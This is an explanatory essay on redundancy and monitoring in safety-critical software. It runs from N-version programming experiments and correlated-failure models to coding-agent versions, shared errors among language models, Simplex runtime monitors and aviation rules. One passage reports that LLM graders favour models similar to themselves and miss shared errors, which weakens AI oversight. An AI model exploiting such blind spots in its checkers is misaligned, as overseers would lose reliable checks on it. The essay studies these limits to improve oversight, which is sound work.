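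Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal without discussing it with the others. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults that the experiment was designed to detect.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's. Six versions never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was 702 failures, or 0.07 percent of inputs.

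To test for independence, they calculated how often versions with these failure rates would fail together by chance. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If P₀ is the probability that no version fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails, then two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. According to the recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this would happen in about 127 tests in a million if the versions failed independently. It actually happened in 1,255, an excess of about 100 standard deviations. In two of the tests, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

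Versions written at universities 3,000 miles apart still failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. Version 20 failed only 936 times in total, so chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding. Other programmers checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

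The published counts also show how well a vote would have identified the faulty version. Across all possible trios of the 27 versions, two versions failed in only 1.7 percent of the cases where one or two of the three failed on an input, so the odd one out was the faulty version at least 98 percent of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but far short of the 9,999 correct decisions in 10,000 that the F-8 designers wanted.

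### What the critics said

Avižienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first results appeared.

The critics mainly claimed that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams each wrote a flight control program in a different language. Only one identical pair turned up among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

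Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults but not tested whether the programs failed together. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, as Knight and Leveson had found in their own programs. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a process much like UCLA's. Its analysts, including Kelly, tested for independence and rejected it too.

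Critics also objected to the student programmers, the 200-case acceptance test and the small scale. The objection to scale was fair, since programs of a few hundred lines reveal little about faults in the connections between the parts of a large system. But the UCLA programmers were also students, and one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. The UCLA specification was much longer, but it prescribed algorithms and variables, which left less room for the versions to differ.

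Joseph's objection is the most relevant to the choice between masking and withdrawal. He argued that two versions failing in different ways should not count as a system failure, because their outputs do not match and so cannot form a wrong majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output has still failed. They are right about a function that has to keep running, but a function with a safe state can stop when all three outputs differ.

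Although the argument around their work was broader, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for only one program, and said that the result might not extend to others. They advised against relying on redundant versions in life-critical systems if the reliability analysis had assumed independence.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and this alone can make independently written programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) model this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all programs teams might write that would fail on input x. A randomly chosen program then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use.

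Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the product E[θ]². The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The result holds even if the teams are completely isolated from each other, because the dependence comes from the problem they are solving.

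Suppose that 1 percent of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. A single program then fails with probability 0.005. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability 0.005², or 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high. When one program fails, the other has a 50 percent chance of failing too.

The table compares populations of programs that have the same average reliability but differ in how they spread their failures over the inputs.

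| Hard inputs | θ on those inputs | One program fails | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.83% | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.0054 |

In the third row, a vote among three programs is no better than a single program, and in the last row it is worse. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot do worse on average than one program if no input makes more than half of the population of programs fail. If some inputs do, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail on those inputs, because most programs get them wrong.

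The model can also be used to calculate how far to trust a majority. On an input x with failure probability θ = θ(x), exactly one of three programs fails with probability 3θ(1 − θ)², and exactly two fail with probability 3θ²(1 − θ). If wrong outputs match, as they must for a yes-or-no answer, the majority in a 2–1 split is therefore wrong with probability θ. A vote is least trustworthy on the hardest inputs, which are also the most likely to produce a disagreement.

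Eckhardt and Lee had no data for estimating θ, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, a single program failed twice in 10,000 runs, and no input made more than a tenth of the programs fail. Reaching a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ took 17 versions, whereas the independence formula predicted five.

Their result applies when every team comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A has difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, then

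P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. Littlewood reached the same conclusion for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

The earlier example shows how much the methods have to differ. Suppose each method has its own 1 percent of hard inputs, with θ = 0.5. If the two sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together. If the methods share a tenth of their hard inputs, the joint failure probability is 0.00025, still ten times the figure for independent failures. To bring it down to that figure, they can share no more than one hard input in 100. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate methods for some systems that need only one working version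 out of several. For a vote among three, they found no simple rule that worked without conditions nobody could check in practice.

### The same program written by coding agents

*Coding agents*, which are language models connected to tools for writing, running and revising code, have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five agent systems running 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200-case acceptance test.

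The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students' programs, but their failures overlapped more. The table compares the two experiments per million tests. The students' figures in the last two rows and the agents' figure in the last row are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
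| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 (127 expected) | 429 (115 expected) |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Share of disagreements in which two of the three were wrong | 1.7% | 11% |

The excess of coincident failures looks smaller for the agents, at under four times the expected number compared with ten times, but this statistic counts a test once whether two versions fail on it or twenty. The results published by Ron and colleagues fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 5,406 would contain at least two of those 18, which gives the average of 131 failures per trio that they report. The 18 versions are a real example of the Eckhardt-Lee model, with θ = 0.375 on 419 inputs in a million and close to zero on most of the others. Going from three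 versions to five would reduce the average only from 131 to about 111.

Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. For example, a circle of radius 1 encloses the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. A smaller group of programs compared angles in a way that rounding made unreliable, much as four students had done with cosines.

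Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Trios averaged a third as many failures as single versions, and 68 percent of trios never failed, against 56 percent of single versions. However, one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the drop in the average. Without it, single versions average 173 failures, and trios reduce that by a factor of only about 1.3 or 1.4. All 11 versions from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance test completed the million tests without a failure, so choosing the best agent would have worked better than mixing agents. The experiment also used a single specification, and each combination wrote only one program, so another run might well produce different numbers.

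### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Language models often agree because they are right, which says nothing about whether they share errors. Two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will both be right on 81 percent of them even if their errors are independent. A vote fails only when models agree on the same wrong answer, and the probability of that for two models is

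P(both wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

The tests on the launch program measured the first factor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, two wrong models agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent at random.

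At Helm's rate, if two of three models are wrong and the third is right, the two wrong models give the same answer and win the vote in 60 percent of cases. In the other 40 percent, all three answers differ, so the system can at least detect that there is no majority.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. An error in the answer key would also inflate the figure, since two models that both gave the correct answer would count as sharing a mistake. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, which neither effect easily explains. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

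Models agreed more often when wrong if they shared a developer or underlying architecture, or if they were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Higher accuracy therefore raised this agreement much more than buying from different suppliers lowered it.

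Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two factors in a single measure of similarity. It compares the agreement observed between two models, c_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they should agree on about 81.3 percent of questions, with both right on 81 percent and both choosing the same wrong option on 0.3 percent. If they agree on 90 percent instead, κ is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident shared error from a near guess.

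Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. To test how similarity affects checking, they had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every grader gave higher scores to models more like itself, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A checker that makes the same errors as the model it checks cannot detect them by comparison, just as comparing the two Mach meters on the F-8 could not reveal the error they shared.

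These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, the errors of today's much more accurate models overlap even more, though these models also make fewer errors.

### What redundancy still gains

N-version programming can be justified if several versions fail less often than one, even if their failures are not independent. Experiments mostly support the claim that they fail less often. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that there was clear evidence of some gain but no agreement on its size. Ron and colleagues cite the software researcher Hatton for the same view.

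Knight and Leveson's reply lists failure rates from three experiments. The last column shows what three equally reliable and independent versions would have achieved.

| Experiment | One version | Majority of three | Three independent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA, 20 versions | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.00011 |
| Kelly, 18 versions | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

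Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17 in the first experiment and 30 in the second. It helped little in Kelly's experiment, but his versions were so unreliable that it would not have helped much even if they had failed independently. His test cases may also have been unusually difficult. The independence formula was most misleading for the most reliable programs, where it was too optimistic by a factor of nearly 30, and safety-critical software is supposed to be even more reliable than those programs.

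Correlated versions are more useful for detecting a fault than for outvoting it. Knight and Leveson describe two systems of the 1980s that compared versions to detect faults. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart, because the aircraft could land safely without it. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed.

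The 2026 experiment gives an idea of the benefit of stopping when versions disagree. If 18 versions share the same 419 failures, a trio that follows the majority accepts a wrong output about 131 times in a million tests, while one that stops at any disagreement does so about 20 times. The second trio would also stop about 1,000 times per million tests, mostly when two of the three programs were right. Withdrawing the function in this way is a good trade-off for a railway signal, but hardly for an unstable aircraft.

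Diversity also lowers the correlation between failures, but the kinds that are easiest to obtain do not lower it much. Ron and colleagues compared the failure patterns of every pair of versions that had failed at least once. They found that 65 percent of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different systems. The share of pairs with no tendency to fail together rose from 12 to 32 percent. In Kim and colleagues' HuggingFace data, when two models of average accuracy with the same developer and architecture were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 54 percent of the time. This fell to 40 percent for models that differed in both developer and architecture, which was still three times the random rate.

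Versions written by different developers or in different programming languages still share a specification, and often have similar training data and methods. Littlewood and Miller's result favours deliberately giving the second version a method or data source with different hard cases. Checking a vane against airspeed does this for sensors. For software, Knight and Leveson suggested copying hardware designers, who search for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them. None of the experiments described here measured how much such deliberate choices reduce correlation between failures in software or language models.

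*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Ordinary testing can remove the faults peculiar to one version and leave those that everyone overlooked, including the people who wrote the tests. Knight and Leveson report that in a later study of eight programs, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

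Even with well-chosen methods, a designer could not prove that the versions were independent enough for an airliner. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the low failure rates required. A test of 300,000 hours without a failure could show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. Two such programs would meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour if their failures were independent. But engineers would have to run the pair for about three billion hours without a joint failure to show by testing that it meets that limit.

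## Learned controllers and their runtime monitors

A neural network can steer a vehicle into danger while every part of it works as its designers intended. An engineer could trace a failure in one of Knight and Leveson's launch programs to a mistake in the code. A network's behaviour instead comes from its training examples, and it may give a wrong output without any sign of trouble when an input is unlike them. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, count this as a fault even though the code and hardware ran without error.

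In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. When it detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for a second, as the developers had programmed it to do because of false alarms.

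### One alarm, four explanations

A *runtime monitor* is a separate system that checks a controller while it operates and can intervene. An alarm from the monitor of a learned controller can mean any of four things:

- a sensor has failed
- the sensors work, but the scene is unlike the training data
- the network has made a mistake on an ordinary scene
- the monitor is wrong

It is sometimes hard to tell a failed sensor from an unfamiliar scene. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists 16 types of camera fault and eight types of fault in lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Some are clearly sensor faults, such as dust on the lens or a camera knocked out of line by a bumpy road. But the list also includes the red and orange tones of an image taken at sunset, which an engineer could equally call an unfamiliar scene.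 An engineer who treats the tones as a camera fault would look for a better camera, while one who treats them as an unfamiliar scene would add more sunset images to the training data.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the monitor is often more likely to be wrong than the network it checks. Suppose the network makes a serious error on one image in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95 percent of those errors but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the other images. In 100,000 images, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten are the monitor's errors.

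Now consider an aircraft on its final approach, 3 kilometres from the runway. A network finds the runway in a camera image, and a computer combines the runway's direction with the aircraft's heading and distance to work out that the aircraft is on the centreline. The satellite receiver, together with a database of runway coordinates, puts it 26 metres to the right. The ambiguity group has six members:

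- the camera, if a knock has turned it half a degree out of line
- the scene, if snow hides the edges of the runway
- the network, if it has misplaced a runway in plain view
- the satellite receiver, if it is picking up reflected signals
- the database, if its coordinates are wrong
- the monitor, if it has paired the image with a position from a few seconds earlier, when the aircraft was still turning onto the approach

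No single extra measurement separates all six.

| Extra evidence | What it separates | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beam of the instrument landing system | Camera, scene and network from receiver and database | The beam uses neither the camera nor the satellites |
| Inertial unit | A jump in the satellite position from a database error | It shows whether the aircraft really moved sideways |
| Second camera feeding the same network | Camera from scene and network | The network gets the same view through another lens |
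| Different network on the same image | Network from camera | A misaligned camera misleads both networks equally |
| The same comparison closer to the runway | Misaligned camera from database | The two errors change differently with distance |
| Recorded data with the times matched | Monitor from everything else | A timing error disappears |

The comparison closer to the runway needs no new equipment. A camera that is half a degree out of line misplaces the runway by 26 metres at 3 kilometres but by 9 metres at 1 kilometre, while a 26-metre database error is the same at both distances. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft covers those 2 kilometres in about half a minute. The pilot can wait that long if the alarm comes early in the approach, but not if it comes just above the runway.

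The hardest causes of error to tell apart are the scene and the network. A second network may make the same mistake in snow, because models often share errors. A test for unfamiliar images gives only statistical evidence and can also be wrong. During the approach, the distinction hardly matters, because the aircraft should stop using the network's estimate in either case.

### Switching to a simpler controller

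The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, makes that switch without a diagnosis. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the architecture was originally meant for safely trying out new, complex controllers on critical systems. The approach is more broadly called *run-time assurance*, and ASTM International's standard F3269 covers its use in aircraft.

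A Simplex system has a learned or otherwise unproven controller, a simpler backup, and a monitor with a switch. It repeats four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out every state the system could reach by the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If the backup could keep the system safe from all of those states, the switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup.

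The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. A drone one metre from a wall and flying towards it at 10 metres per second has not yet hit anything, but no controller can save it. Let S be the set of states that are safe at this moment, and let R be the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the system inside S from then on. The learned controller may stay in charge for another interval Δ only if

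Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R,

where Reach(x, Δ) is the set of all states the system could get to from its present state x within that time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this calculation, *reachability analysis*, as a concrete basis for the decision to switch, provided that the computer can finish it in the time available.

For the drone, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, a the strongest acceleration the network might command, and b the braking power of the backup. The monitor must switch when

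d < vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the drone might cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a and b both 5 metres per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitor switches about 12 metres from the wall. Braking immediately would take 10 metres, and the other 2 metres are a margin in case the network accelerates before the next check.

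The backup only has to keep the system safe, not do the learned controller's job. For the drone, that means stopping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

This arrangement moves most of the work of proving safety from the network to the monitor, switch and backup. In the original design, engineers certify the monitor and backup in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes. Alternatively, the computer can check the backup during operation by simulating each command, followed by the backup's response, before accepting it. If the simulated path is safe, the computer stores it. Otherwise, the system follows the last safe path stored.

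Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 fighters, and the checks provably prevent collisions even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

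A Simplex monitor does not determine why a command was dangerous. The drone brakes whether the network misjudged an ordinary wall or had never encountered a glass one. If the monitor is too cautious, the drone also brakes when there is no danger, and it may be slow to resume. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control forever once it takes over.

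Their own design can return control to the network and retrain it after an unsafe command. They applied it to a ground rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Returning control carries a risk like the one on Malaysia Airlines 124, where the software started using a failed accelerometer again. The drone may be in a safe state, but the scene that confused the network may still be in front of it. Retraining helps only if the network was at fault, so it also depends on a diagnosis.

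### When both controllers use the bad sensor

Switching to the backup is safe, whichever component may have failed, only if the backup depends on none of the suspected components. Suppose the drone's range sensor reads 5 metres too far, and the monitor and backup both use that sensor. The monitor switches to the backup when the reading falls to 12 metres, but the wall is then only 7 metres away. The drone brakes as hard as it can but still hits the wall at more than 5 metres per second. If the sensor sticks at 30 metres, the monitor never switches.

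The proof that the backup can stop in time is still correct, but it applies to the computer's estimate of the state, which may be wrong. A designer can allow for small errors by making the drone switch earlier, for example at 13 metres instead of 12 if the sensor is accurate to within 1 metre. That margin covers ordinary inaccuracy but not a stuck sensor.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of the Japanese lunar lander Resilience, which came down hard on 6 June 2025 after its laser range finder began to give wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres. A backup controller using the same range finder would have received the same wrong altitudes.

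The remedy is to give the monitor and backup their own source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, and favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor over copies of the same learned component. The Uber car had something close to this in the emergency braking system of the Volvo it was built on, but according to the NTSB, that system was switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

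The proof also assumes that the vehicle still responds as the model predicts. If damage halves the drone's braking power, it needs 20 metres to stop, but the monitor still starts braking only 12 metres from the wall. The drone then hits the wall at more than 6 metres per second, even with perfect sensors.

### Finding the faulty part of a perception system

A diagnosis can identify which sensors the backup can still safely use. In a self-driving car, the parts to diagnose include the *perception system*, the sensors and software that determine the car's location and what surrounds it.

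*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies the theory of computers that test one another to a system that locates a car. The satellite receiver gives an absolute position, and so does lidar when software matches its scans to a map. Successive lidar scans, successive camera images and the inertial unit give only the car's movement from one moment to the next. If the two absolute positions disagree, either could be wrong, as with the two vanes. But if the satellite position jumps by 10 metres between two tall buildings and the three movement estimates show no jump, the satellite receiver is probably at fault.

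Extra modules help only if there are enough comparisons between them. For example, a ring of five processors can locate one faulty processor but not two, because only one other processor tests each one.

Comparisons between learned components are also unreliable when the components share errors. In the 2022 paper, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone calculated how much this matters for the obstacle detection system of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their version has three detectors, which use a camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth module that fuses the results. They defined 16 possible faults and 18 tests, each of which compares two modules' lists of obstacles.

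| What the tests can be relied on to do | Faults the system is guaranteed to locate |
|---|---|
| Fail whenever any of the faults they check for is present | Up to 5 |
| Fail unless all of the faults they check for are present | Up to 3 |
| Pass when there is no fault, with no promise otherwise | 0 |

The last row describes the easiest kind of test to build. The guarantee therefore depends at least as much on the quality of the tests as on their number.

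Even without a guarantee, a program can look for the most probable explanation. The group tried several methods on ten simulated driving scenarios, such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle, in different weather and light. The probabilistic method in the table below, a *factor graph*, learns from recorded data how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The simple rule treats everything involved in a failed test as faulty. The ranking rule treats the source that the designers trust least as faulty, with the radar ranked as most trusted and the camera as least.

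| Method | Accuracy in identifying wrong outputs | Accuracy in identifying faulty modules | Accuracy in detecting that some fault exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Ranking rule | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Simple rule | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

Wrong outputs were easier to identify than faulty modules because most tests compare outputs directly. The factor graph was worst at simply detecting faults because it sometimes explained a failed test as a false alarm when the fault was real, which is a risk for any method that allows for monitor errors. The accuracy figures make the methods look better than they are, since every healthy part correctly labelled as healthy counts as a success. The factor graph's reported *recall* was 67 percent, meaning that it found about two-thirds of the faults present.

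The monitor worked well in an extra scenario in which a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the monitor flagged the camera's output 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. The alarm stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and both the camera and the lidar missed it. In ten more runs in different conditions, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

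The same paper gives a limit on the average number of mistakes per diagnosis:

h ≤ ĥ + N√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where ĥ is the average over m recorded samples, N is the number of possible faults, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 16 faults, the 1,650 samples the group collected and 95 percent confidence, the second term is about half a mistake. Reducing it to a hundredth of a mistake would take about 4.7 million samples. They would also have to be independent and come from the same mix of conditions as future drives. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart on one drive are not independent, and an unfamiliar scene is by definition not part of the mix.

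In Han and colleagues' method, a robot chooses its own active tests. Suppose a space robot counts the distinctive points in its camera images and finds only 20. Either a damaged camera or smooth ground could explain this. If the robot turns towards a field of boulders, a healthy camera might find 200 points and a damaged one 60. The method predicts the test results for each possible manoeuvre under each suspected fault, then looks for the manoeuvre whose predictions differ most, with a penalty for straying from the mission. In their demonstration, a robot exploring an asteroid changes its orientation to distinguish between sensor damage, a moving scene and poor visibility. The method assumes one fault at a time, and engineers must first measure how each fault affects the tests, so it does not cover unlisted faults.

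*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a method that looks for the cause of a failure after it has happened. HINT uses language models to analyse recordings of failures in Apollo. It first narrows the fault to one module and then compares that module's code with its design documents.

In one of their examples, a car would not overtake a nearly stationary vehicle because its prediction module wrongly predicted that the vehicle would move into its path. The planning module seemed to be at fault, but it had responded sensibly to that prediction. A faulty condition in the prediction module's more than 29,000 lines of code had discarded valid predictions before the software chose among them. Collecting more training data for the learned part of the system would not have fixed the problem.

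HINT has to distinguish the original fault from its later effects, from another module's attempt to compensate, and from harmless oddities. If the measure follows the usual convention, HINT placed the faulty class, a unit of code, among its first five suggestions for 77.8 percent of real bugs. That is useful to a programmer, who can check all five, but a car in traffic has to act on a single diagnosis.

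### Adapting to damage without naming it

A controller can also change its behaviour until the vehicle works again, without identifying the damaged part. Cully, Clune and colleagues did this with a six-legged robot in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015). Before the tests, they used a simulation to map about 13,000 gaits and the expected speed of each. The damaged robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, and revised the expected speeds of similar gaits. It stopped when it found a gait nearly as fast as the highest speed it still expected from any gait. Under five kinds of leg damage, including missing legs, the robot found a working gait in less than two minutes.

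A faster method learns to adapt during training. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulations with varying friction, loads and motor strength. One network summarises the last half-second of movement in eight numbers, and another uses them to control the legs. No single number has to represent a weak motor or a heavy load. In real-world trials on unfamiliar ground, the robot succeeded every time on sand, mud and tall grass, 80 percent of the time on piles of cement and pebbles, and 70 percent of the time down the steps of a hiking trail. The trials did not test how it handles damage.

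The best-known demonstration on an aircraft was in 2008, when Rockwell Collins flew a small unmanned model of an F/A-18 fighter and ejected about 60 percent of one wing. The adaptive controller regained control and landed the aircraft, but a single demonstration cannot establish a success rate.

An adaptive controller does not need to identify the failed component when several faults call for the same response. If an aircraft turns too slowly, a larger command may help whether a control surface is bent, a motor is weak or ice has formed on the wing. Taheri and colleagues describe a 2024 method by O'Connell and colleagues that estimates actuator faults from the aircraft's response, although that response also reflects forces missing from the model. The controller can then compensate for the faults, and engineers do not have to list every possible kind of damage in advance.

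But most adaptive controllers assume that the sensors are right. Suppose a pilot asks for the nose to rise at 2 degrees per second and the gyroscope reads 1. If the elevator has lost half its effect, doubling the command is the correct response. If the gyroscope is reading half the true rate, as in one of the F-8 tests, doubling the command makes the nose rise at 4 degrees per second. By doubling the command, the controller implicitly diagnoses an elevator fault.

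Adaptation can also go wrong without a faulty sensor. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket aircraft with an adaptive flight control system broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The system adjusted its own *gain*, the strength of its response to an error. Adams had recovered from a spin at about five times the speed of sound when the system began to oscillate. The oscillation kept the system from lowering the gain as the air grew denser, and the pitching became violent enough to destroy the aircraft.

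These controllers are hard to certify because their behaviour depends on what has happened to them since testing. An 80 percent success rate is impressive for a robot on rubble but far too low for an aircraft. Trial and error works for a robot that can fall over and try another gait, but an aircraft near the ground may not get a second attempt.

Placing an adaptive controller inside a Simplex system would limit the harm the controller can do while the vehicle is undamaged. After damage, when the controller is most useful, the monitor's calculation of what the backup can do may be wrong. Either the monitor then needs its own estimate of the damage, or the backup needs enough margin to cope with it.

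### What aviation regulators ask for

European regulators have proposed rules for machine learning in aircraft but have not finished them, and existing standards suit it poorly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that standards such as DO-178, the main one for aircraft software, assume that developers work from requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data. A trained network has no lines of code that carry out a particular requirement, so an assessor cannot trace the requirement to its code as they would in conventional software.

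In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI systems into four levels. Level 0 systems process information without a direct link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A network that lands an aircraft with nobody ready to take over would be Level 3.

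According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's formal proposal, published in November 2025, covers only Levels 1 and 2 and leaves *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train controllers by trial and reward, for later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Guidance on Level 3 and reinforcement learning first appeared in a draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August. Meanwhile, the agency can handle individual projects through *special conditions*, requirements written for a particular design. According to its 2023 roadmap, it was already applying its earlier guidance this way.

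EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. It also wants evidence from abnormal and extreme conditions, and warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The suggested questions do not cover whether a monitor can distinguish a failed camera from an unfamiliar scene. An applicant could therefore answer them with a system that detects a problem and switches to a backup without identifying the cause, though the backup would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules on single and common-cause failures.

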